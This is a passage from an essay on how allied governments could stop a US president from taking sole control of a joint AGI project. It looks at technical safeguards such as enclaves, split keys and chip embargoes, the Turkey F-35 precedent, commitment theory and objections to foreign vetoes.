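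Some chips already have a weaker form of this protection, called a secure enclave, which keeps data secret even from the machine's owner. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK government's AI institute. They put a model and a set of biology questions into an enclave so neither side had to reveal its material to the other. Once everything was set up, the test took less than two hours. The model was GPT-2, which is small, old and public, so the trial provides little evidence of whether an enclave would protect a frontier model from a government that has its own engineers in the building.

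Ansari wrote that the enclaves on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several chips, though the company had indicated that it would add this. Training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of chips. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from the enclaves on Intel's processors. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, because they can't expect unbreakable hardware. In a joint project, such hardware would give the allies early warning, but they would still need some way to respond.

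Allies could also divide the running model between countries. A model does its calculations in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes giving a small but crucial part of the work, such as one layer, to a monitored data centre. If that data centre were in Canada, the Canadian government could stop the model by switching off the computers there. This arrangement would slow the model's answers and require a reliable connection. Engineers who had all the other layers might also be able to train a replacement for the missing one.

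In principle, the chips could also compute on weights that stay encrypted throughout, using the kind of encryption in *HE-OFT*, but this is far slower than ordinary computing. Someone must also refresh the encrypted data after a limited number of multiplications, and when *HE-OFT*'s participants do this together, all of them must take part. A project that used this method could not easily continue if some founders were absent or refused to take part.

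None of these methods helps if someone has already made an unprotected copy, so the allies would have to control every copy from the first day of training. American engineers would also still know how they built the model, so a president who lost the weights could order them to train another one. The methods would then delay the president only for as long as that training took.

### Chips and the machines that make them

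To train a replacement he would need chips, and foreign companies dominate much of the supply. Belfield pointed out in 2024 that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies in the world, while the goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The most important suppliers outside the United States are in five countries:

- **Netherlands:** ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.
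- **Germany:** Zeiss makes the mirrors inside those machines.
- **South Korea:** SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Samsung also makes advanced processors.
- **Japan:** several companies supply silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and other chipmaking equipment.
- **Taiwan:** TSMC manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's.

Forethought suggests that before joining, the first four, which would all be founding members, could threaten to withhold equipment or to supply China instead. Taiwan's factories matter most, but Taiwan would not be a founder. It also relies on American weapons and support against China, so it would be unlikely to cut off the United States over a dispute about the project's rules.

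An embargo is most effective against a president who is still trying to build AGI. Ansari cites a finding that the computing power behind the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a president whose stock of chips stopped growing would have a quarter of the computing power a leading run needed after one year, and a sixteenth after two. But his existing chips would keep working, and if they could run AGI well enough for his purposes, he might not mind falling behind the frontier.

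The president could also prepare for an embargo by stockpiling AI chips. These are scarce and expensive, so suppliers would probably notice an unusually large order, but they might welcome it. An embargo on lithography machines would take longer to have an effect than one on finished chips, because machines already in American factories would keep running until they needed parts or service that only ASML could provide.

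The United States has subsidised domestic factories to reduce its dependence on allied chips, and TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024. Belfield doubted that the subsidies would do enough, since TSMC planned to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. Even so, each new American factory slightly reduces the allies' leverage, so they would gain more by using it to win strong terms at the start than by saving it for a crisis ten years later.

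The suppliers depend on the United States too. ASML's machines use a light source made in San Diego, and the US government has used its control over American technology to limit what foreign companies sell to China. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defence, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could take over that role. An embargo would also slow the American project relative to China's, which most allies would dislike.

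### Turkey and the F-35

Belfield compares his proposed partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the work but the United States gets first access to the aircraft's advanced capabilities. The programme has already lost Turkey, which made essential parts. Turkey joined in 1999, later committed $175 million to development and planned to buy 100 aircraft, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s*. It then bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The Pentagon argued that operating the S-400 near F-35s could help Russia learn to detect them. Turkey proposed a joint technical group to examine the problem, but Washington refused.

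Turkey received its first Russian S-400 equipment on 12 July 2019, and five days later the Trump administration announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 program. Ten Turkish manufacturers were making more than 900 parts for the aircraft. Defense One's *Ejecting Turkey from the F-35 Effort* (2019) gives the Pentagon's estimate that replacing them would cost $500 million to $600 million. That is about 4% to 5% of the estimated $12.1 billion cost of developing one set of F-35 upgrades, as reported by GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

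The Pentagon wanted to stop buying the parts from Turkey by March 2020, but replacing them took longer. By that date the programme had found new sources for 1,005 parts, though GAO reported that manufacturers were not yet making 15 important ones fast enough. Defense News (2020) cites a contractor's estimate that some new suppliers would need more than a year to get started. The programme decided to keep taking Turkish parts until about 2022 to avoid delays and extra costs, according to BloombergQuint's *F-35 Part Shortage Grows as GAO Flags Risk of Turkey’s Exit*.

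Turkey lost much more than the United States did. Washington Examiner's *Lockheed* reports that Turkey stood to lose over $9 billion in future work, and it received no aircraft. Lockheed Martin formally handed over the first jet in Texas in June 2018, but the aircraft stayed in the United States for training. Six jets built for Turkey are still in storage there. Allies who owned part of an American data centre could likewise be denied the use of hardware they own.

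Turkey's place in the supply chain made removing it from the F-35 programme slower and more expensive, but did not prevent it. The parts were good and cheap, as a Lockheed executive acknowledged in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Most Turkish-Made F-35 Parts Already Re-Sourced Among US Companies*, but other companies could learn to make them. Turkey also never fully tested its leverage. Its manufacturers wanted to stay in the programme and kept delivering parts. If they had suddenly stopped in July 2019, production would have been held up until replacements were ready.

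ASML would be much harder to replace. Belfield notes that China has tried for decades to build its own chip supply chain without success. The Netherlands could therefore expect its embargo to hurt the United States for much longer than a Turkish one would have, but it would still face American retaliation while the embargo lasted.

The dispute may now be ending on American terms. When the Pentagon began to exclude Turkey in June 2019, it said its steps could be reversed and Turkey could stay if it gave up the Russian system (Department of Defense briefing). In early December 2026, Trump said the United States would supply the jets because Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s. He gave no delivery date, and his officials still have to verify the transfer.

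### Deadlock and theft

Devices strong enough to stop a president could also stop the project when he had done nothing wrong. If each founding country had its own switch, a newly elected government in one of them, or hackers who got into its system, could halt the project. An ally could also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated trade dispute. American officials would see this as a serious danger if China were close behind.

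The project could address this by requiring more than one government to agree. If six of the nine founders had to approve each licence, a single refusal would not stop the chips, but four allied refusals would. The treaty could also let any one founder order a pause of a few days, and require four to extend it. The pause would give the other founders time to investigate an alarm, though a president could use those days to pressure the most hesitant allies.

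Keys can also be lost or destroyed. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the keys that issue licences would make the chips permanently useless. Under a six-of-nine rule, losing four shares would lock everyone out of the weights. Backups in several places would reduce this risk, but each backup would give a thief another target.

American security agencies would probably worry most about theft. If nine countries each held a full copy of the weights, and each copy had a 10% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one would be 61%. If each country instead held one share of a decryption key that required any six of the nine shares, with the same 10% risk per share, the chance of thieves getting enough shares would be about 1 in 16,000, and they would still need the encrypted weights.

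This calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, which is optimistic. The founders would probably use the same software, so one flaw could expose several shares, and a capable intelligence service would try to steal all of them. The calculation also covers only stored weights, but every data centre that ran the model would be another target unless the protected chips worked as their designers hope.

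In reply to the security objection, Belfield argues that the United States already shares very sensitive secrets with its NATO, AUKUS and Five Eyes partners. He also proposes keeping every cluster on American soil, which might reassure the US government but would put all the computers within the president's reach.

The project could compromise by holding shares of the encryption key in every founding country but running the model in only one or two allied countries. It would have few foreign sites to defend and could guard them heavily. The host governments would have to accept outside security officers and strict vetting of their own staff. A president who wanted sole control of the project would pressure these governments first.

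## When the cost of leaving would change a president's decision

Allies can make a president worse off for abandoning a joint AGI project, but they cannot make it impossible for him to withdraw formally or to stay in and break the rules. His decision therefore depends on whether he would lose more than he gained. Since the 1950s economists and political scientists have studied a general version of this problem, which is how someone who will later have a reason to break a promise can persuade others to rely on it.

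### How a promise becomes believable

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government could make a threat more believable by making it impossible, or very damaging, to back down. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. A leader who ties his hands exposes himself to a penalty that he will suffer only if he breaks his word, such as the anger of voters who heard him give it. A leader who sinks costs spends money in advance, for example by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever he does next.

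Money already spent on an AGI project should not affect a president's decision to leave it. What the United States has spent on a data centre in Canada is gone whether he stays or leaves, though he should still consider the loss of access to the data centre. Past spending is more useful to allies as evidence that he intends to stay, since a president who planned to leave within a year would be unlikely to pay for computers in Canada. In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands (making it harmful to themselves to back down later) than by sinking costs (spending money up front), although tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff, and Fearon calls it a puzzle that real leaders sometimes do.

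During the Peloponnesian Wars, Greek states exchanged hostages to back up peace agreements, as Reiter recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025). Economists use "hostage" for anything valuable that someone forfeits by cheating. Williamson observed in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that such commitments mostly accompany irreversible, specialised investments. For example, the owner of a factory that makes parts for only one customer loses heavily if the relationship ends.

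*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) gives a formal condition for when a hostage works. One person decides whether to trust another, who can then honour the trust or abuse it. Suppose honouring it is worth *R* to the second person, abusing it is worth *T*, and he loses a hostage worth *K* if he abuses it. He will honour the trust if *K* is greater than *T* − *R*. For instance, an employer might pay for an employee's training on condition that he repays part of the cost if he quits. If another job would be worth €10,000 more to him, he would stay if the repayment were more than €10,000.

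People who expect to deal with each other again often don't need hostages, because each can punish the other later. Raub notes that this may fail when someone has a "golden opportunity" to cheat, one so attractive that later punishment can't outweigh it. Sole control of AGI could be the most attractive such opportunity a president has ever had.

A hostage can also show what kind of person is offering it. An employee who buys a house near his new job probably doesn't expect to leave soon. A president who let allies hold part of the key to the model weights would give them some reason to trust him. That wouldn't give them a reason to trust his successor, who offered nothing but would still face the cost of leaving. Allies should therefore care more about the size of that cost than about the founding president's sincerity.

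Some governments want to bind their successors. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, Moravcsik (2000) asks why European governments agreed after the Second World War to let an international court judge how they treated their own citizens. He argues that they gave up some sovereignty to "lock in" policies they feared a later government would reverse, rather than because powerful democracies pushed weaker states into it or activists persuaded them. New democracies had the most to gain because their institutions were the most fragile. Dictatorships and long-established democracies were less willing to accept binding commitments.

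A president and Congress could use an AGI treaty to limit a future president they feared. But the United States is a long-established democracy, and its leaders may not think they need foreign help to protect its constitution. The president who signed the treaty would also have to accept its limits, perhaps for years, before they applied to a successor.

### Tests of the theory

Researchers have mostly tested for audience costs, the punishment voters impose on leaders who break their word. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence, using experiments embedded in opinion surveys. Respondents disapproved of leaders who threatened another country and then backed down, and disapproved more if the leader had escalated further first. The effect was especially strong among politically active citizens. Trager points out in *The Political Costs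 of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare this cost with the political cost of going to war. A president deciding whether to leave an AGI project would be making that sort of comparison, so evidence that audience costs exist does not show that they would change the decision.

Real crises provide less support. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any sign of audience costs. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to avoid those costs. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

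Statistical work on international disputes suggests the opposite. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fits a model to monthly records of disputes between 1993 and 2007 and finds that audience costs encouraged countries to stand firm in 78% of directed pairs, which count each pair of countries once from each side. This method infers the costs from how governments behaved, so its result depends on how well the model describes their decisions. Snyder and Borghard looked for the costs in the history of particular crises, which is a harder test to pass.

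Threats of war are also an imperfect guide to promises of cooperation. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2014) reports a survey experiment on trade agreements, which are closer to an AGI treaty. Learning that their leader had broken an agreement affected people with no opinion on free trade but had little effect on those who already supported or opposed it. Many voters might start without a view on who should govern AGI, which would help the allies. But a president who meant to leave could campaign against the project first, and supporters who came to agree with him would probably forgive the broken promise.

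Reiter argues that governments seldom bind themselves when they promise to go to war, and that when they do, they bind themselves as loosely as they can. He finds that every alliance since 1945 is worded flexibly enough for members to stay out of a war without violating the treaty, and that, given this wording, there have been no clear violations. The good record of compliance is therefore little evidence that a treaty can make a government do something it badly wants to avoid. Reiter limits his claim to promises of war, where a mistake can be catastrophic, and expects governments to bind themselves more readily when they value credibility more than flexibility. American negotiators might well think that a mistake about AGI could be catastrophic too, and ask for the same loopholes.

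Martin is similarly cautious about international organisations in *International Institutions* (2010), a draft paper that applies Fearon's distinction to them and calls them "weak commitments" in its subtitle. The size of the cost also seems to matter. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested Fearon's two kinds of signal and two others in experiments, and found that all four could make a promise more believable when the costs were high, but only one could when the costs were low.

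Moravcsik tested his theory against the confidential deliberations and negotiating positions behind the European Convention on Human Rights, and found that they supported it. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* objects that the design of his study and several later ones "prevents firm conclusions". The decisions they examined did not necessarily give an institution real authority to monitor a government and publicise its actions. Governments could likewise join an AGI treaty, and appear to bind their successors, without giving the allies any power that a president would have to respect.

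### A condition for leaving

Raub's condition can be adapted to a president. He leaves, or breaks the rules, when

*G* > *D* + *P* + λ*S*

*G* is what the president would gain from sole control if he kept everything the project had. *D* is the capability he would lose because allies withheld it. *P* is the political damage he would suffer at home, including trouble with Congress, voters and his own officials. *S* is the harm the allies would do to the United States, for example through trade restrictions. λ (lambda) is the share of that harm he would feel. If λ is 1, he minds the country's losses as much as his own, and if it is 0, he doesn't mind them at all.

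The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Before training | With a working model on US soil |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from sole control, *G* | 50 | 100 |
| Lost capability, *D* | 60 | 10 |
| Political cost at home, *P* | 10 | 10 |
| Harm to the country that he feels, λ*S* | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
| Total cost of leaving | 90 | 40 |
| Decision | Stays | Leaves |

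Before training, the president needs allied chips, money and engineers, and he would lose more by leaving than he could gain. Once a working model is running in Virginia, the treaty and the allies' threats are unchanged, but sole control is worth twice as much and he needs the allies far less.

To keep him in the project at the second stage, the allies would have to raise *D* from 10 to at least 70. They could instead threaten the country with four times as much harm, raising *S* from 40 to 160, but he would feel only half of it and the allies would suffer too. If AGI were so powerful that *G* reached 1,000, even a *D* of 900 would not keep him in with the other costs unchanged.

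The example assumes that *P* and λ stay the same, which favors the allies. A president who could use AGI to stay in office would have less to fear from voters and Congress, and if AI did much of the country's work, he might also depend less on a healthy economy. If *P* fell to 0 and λ to 0.1, the cost of leaving would be 14.

The devices in a joint project raise different parts of this cost, and most of them lose strength as the project succeeds.

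| Device | What it raises | What happens once a model works |
|---|---|---|
| Allied money and engineers | *D* | He needs few of either to run a finished model |
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | *D* | He can use the chips he has, though growth slows |
| Data centres abroad | *D* | The American half may be enough to run the model |
| Split keys and chip licences | *D* | They stay strong if he has no unprotected copy and no way round the chips' controls |
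| Votes, inspections and published reports | *P* | They still expose a breach, but he may fear exposure less |
| Withdrawal statutes and notice periods | *P* | They still give opponents time, but he may ignore them |
| Forfeited shares and trade retaliation | *S* | The country still suffers, but he may feel less of it |

Split keys are the main exception. The weights they protect become more valuable as the model improves, so *D* can grow along with *G*. If the president could not run the model at all without allied consent, *D* might be 90, and he would lose 120 by leaving and gain only 100. This depends on the technology withstanding a government with physical access to the chips, which engineers have not yet demonstrated.

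The condition leaves out much of how presidents decide. A president might misjudge the allies, act in anger, or give an order that his officials refuse to carry out. He might also leave because he believed the project was endangering the country. The condition is still useful for identifying which safeguards would matter at which stage, and for judging how much trust good behaviour deserves.

A president who stayed in the project for years before AGI might be waiting until he would gain by leaving. In the example, he would be 40 worse off if he left before training and 60 better off if he left after it. If he could foresee this, he would attend the meetings, pay the country's share and obey the votes until the model worked. Allies could not tell him apart from a president who intended to keep his word, and might relax their safeguards shortly before he had reason to leave.

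### Whether allies would act

Williamson's argument also requires that whoever holds the hostage be willing to take it. If carrying out a threat would hurt the allies more than giving in, the president has reason to ignore it. Leaving the agreement would cause some losses automatically, but allied ministers would have to choose to impose an embargo or a trade penalty, and take the blame for it.

Suppose that before training, 50 of the 60 points of lost capability, and all the harm to the country, depended on the allies choosing to act. If the president put the chance that they would act at *q*, his expected cost of leaving would be 20 + 70*q*. Since the gain from leaving would be 50, he would stay only if *q* were at least about 43%. Once there was a working model on American soil, the gain would be 100 and the cost only 40 even if the allies were certain to retaliate, so he would leave.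 The allies' reputation for firmness would therefore matter most in the early years of the project.

The allies' dependence on American defence would weaken that reputation. Japan and South Korea would have to consider the threat from North Korea and China before cutting off supplies, and Germany would have to consider the threat from Russia. If allied hospitals, banks and armed forces also came to rely on the project's models, a president who controlled the data centres could threaten to switch the models off. The allies would then have more to lose from a confrontation, and the president would have less.

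The allies' interests would also differ. A Dutch embargo on chipmaking machines would cost the Netherlands a great deal and New Zealand almost nothing, although both would benefit if it worked. Each government would prefer another to go first. The president could encourage them to wait by offering early access to new models to governments that did not object.

Allies should find it easier to refuse to help a president than to organise a punishment. If each ally had a 70% chance of standing firm, independently of the others, an embargo that needed the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to act together would happen 34% of the time. If unlocking the weights required the consent of five of the eight allies, four refusals would be enough to stop him, and the chance of at least four would be 94%. The chances would not really be independent, because the president would be pressing all eight governments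 at once, but the comparison favours arrangements that require allies' consent over ones that depend on their retaliation.

Most of the founding leaders would also leave office within ten years, and some of their successors might admire the president or owe him favours. The allies could use Moravcsik's method to bind their own future governments by passing laws that imposed penalties automatically after an agreed finding of breach. A new government that wanted to spare the president would then have to repeal the law publicly.

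An allied leader might even want to take part. AGI that could keep an American president in power could do the same for a prime minister, and the president could offer to share it. The president would need five such partners to unlock the weights or change the AI's loyalties lawfully. But other kinds of breach might require only their silence, and leaders who would never join a seizure of power might still agree to stay silent in return for security guarantees.

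Forethought, however, expects frightened governments to take much greater risks if they believe AGI is near. It suggests they could bar their citizens from working on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or in extreme cases threaten cyber attacks or strikes on data centres. It concedes that many of these moves seem unlikely today. Fear might also lead a government to make peace with the president quickly if it believed he already had a decisive weapon. Allied threats would therefore be most credible after governments had recognised the danger but before anyone had AGI.

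### An allied project without the United States

Allies would be more willing to confront a president if they could continue the project without the United States. When the United States proposed a global satellite system in the 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival. Forethought reports that they realised their technology was not good enough and settled for the best terms they could get.

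The most developed plan for an alternative in AI is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes that "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI skills and resources but not enough of either to stay at the frontier alone, share computing power, researchers and data to build their own leading models. The *Blueprint* argues that countries without such models must either depend on American or Chinese systems, which their owners could restrict or cut off, or use less AI and fall behind.

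The partnership would have a few core sites, to bring enough talented people together, and would connect computers elsewhere. Members could contribute money, equipment, data or staff, and would get guaranteed access to the models. Abecassis and colleagues worry that long searches for consensus slowed earlier international projects, so they propose that governments oversee the project but leave daily decisions to appointed managers.

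They are most optimistic about researchers, because 87 of the 100 most-cited in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many researchers the partnership could count on, since it includes people who have made their careers in America and may not want to leave. But a president who drove the allies out of a joint project might help persuade some of them to go.

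Computing power is a bigger problem. According to the data the blueprint uses, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, nearly 14 times the 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. The European Union planned five large centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. That would be enough to train serious models, but most of the chips would come from American companies, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. A president could try to block further sales, just as the allies could try to block sales of chipmaking equipment to the United States.

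Nobody knows how much the allies would have to spend on a project of their own. The blueprint projects that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028 and the leading training run $6.6 billion, but it warns that its method is unreliable and cites much higher forecasts, including one of clusters costing over $1 trillion by 2030. Forethought expects a single training run to cost $1 trillion, in which case the eight allied founders' 15% share would be $150 billion, about seven times the blueprint's figure for the 2028 cluster. The allies could afford their own project for much less than that share if the blueprint is right, but they could not keep up if Forethought is right. Europe's EFAI laboratory is too small under either forecast.

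Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership can be useful without leading the field, because even a slightly weaker model would reduce members' dependence on the United States and give them more influence in negotiations. Such a model would help the allies most before they joined an American project, when a working alternative could win them better terms. It would help less after a president had taken AGI for himself, particularly if AGI sped up his own research. The blueprint itself predicts that AI able to do the work of top AI researchers will widen the leader's advantage.

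Allies would also struggle to pay for both projects. They could instead run a smaller programme alongside the joint one, with enough engineers and computers to expand it in an emergency. The US would probably object, because Forethought's design bans frontier training outside the joint project, and allowing a reserve programme would make the allies' threat to leave more credible.

### Objections to binding a president

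Under Forethought's plan, four allied governments could stop a US president from deploying a model that he had promised in his campaign and that Congress supported. They might do so to protect their own companies or to win an unrelated argument. Americans who disliked the result could vote out the president but not the allied leaders who had blocked him, such as the prime minister of Japan. Even if such a check prevents a worse danger, it is more troubling than one in the US constitution because the public cannot remove it.

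Moravcsik's theory strengthens this objection. A government that locks in its policy by treaty takes a decision away from the next electorate, and its reasons for doing so need not be democratic. Moravcsik extends the theory to governments that coordinated conservative reaction. An American administration could similarly use an AGI treaty to protect a commercial arrangement or a political programme that it expected to lose at the next election.

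Supporters of shared control can answer that Congress would have approved the vetoes, and that people abroad should also have some say over a technology that might leave their governments powerless. The vetoes would also cover only part of the project, because the United States would decide most matters by its own majority. These are fair arguments for the rule against making the AI loyal to one person, which no president has a legitimate reason to break. They are weaker for deployment, where allies could block ordinary policy choices. A treaty could limit the allied veto to changes that would help someone escape elections, courts or outside oversight, and let the United States decide on other uses. Lawyers would then argue about where the veto applied, but a president would find it harder to claim that the allies had overruled the voters.

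Allied vetoes could also slow the project's response to an emergency. A hostile government might launch an AI-driven cyber attack that the project could stop only by deploying a new model at once. If the allies needed a week to consult their cabinets, the delay could allow the kind of harm their vetoes were meant to prevent. Forethought replies that letting the United States decide most questions would make the project faster, and that pooled resources could give it a larger lead. A lead would give the project time to pause a dangerous training run, but would not help against an attack already under way. To allow a quick response to such an attack, governments could agree in advance on defensive uses that a president could order for a few days without a vote. They would have to restrict what he could do with that power, because a president planning a takeover would probably begin by declaring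 an emergency.

The United States might also refuse to join. Reiter's findings suggest that governments resist giving up flexibility when a mistake could be disastrous, and Raub notes that the hostages people offer are usually modest. For example, contracts often make an employee repay some of his training costs, but seldom an amount that would ruin him. Hostages are modest partly because things can go wrong through nobody's fault. A president could reasonably fear losing access to the models because of a false accusation or a faulty licence system.

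Forethought replies that the project would help the United States secure allied talent, money and chips while leaving it in control of most decisions. The Intelsat precedent partly supports this. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it committed itself to an international one without consulting its future partners or facing much pressure from them. It wanted other countries' goodwill in its contest with the Soviet Union, and it gave up little that it needed. The precedent is limited because AGI might help a president stay in office, which satellites could not do.

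Forethought also says that allied threats may not have to be very credible to bring the United States in, because the allies would not be asking for much. But if the terms demand little of Washington, a president may also lose little by breaking them. The allies might get stronger terms if they negotiated while American leaders still thought of AI as something like electricity, important but unlikely to give anyone lasting power. Few people in Washington would then expect a future president to want to escape the agreement, so they might give up his freedom to do so in exchange for little. Forethought considers this view of AI the more likely one among American leaders, but thinks it also makes them less likely to create a joint project.
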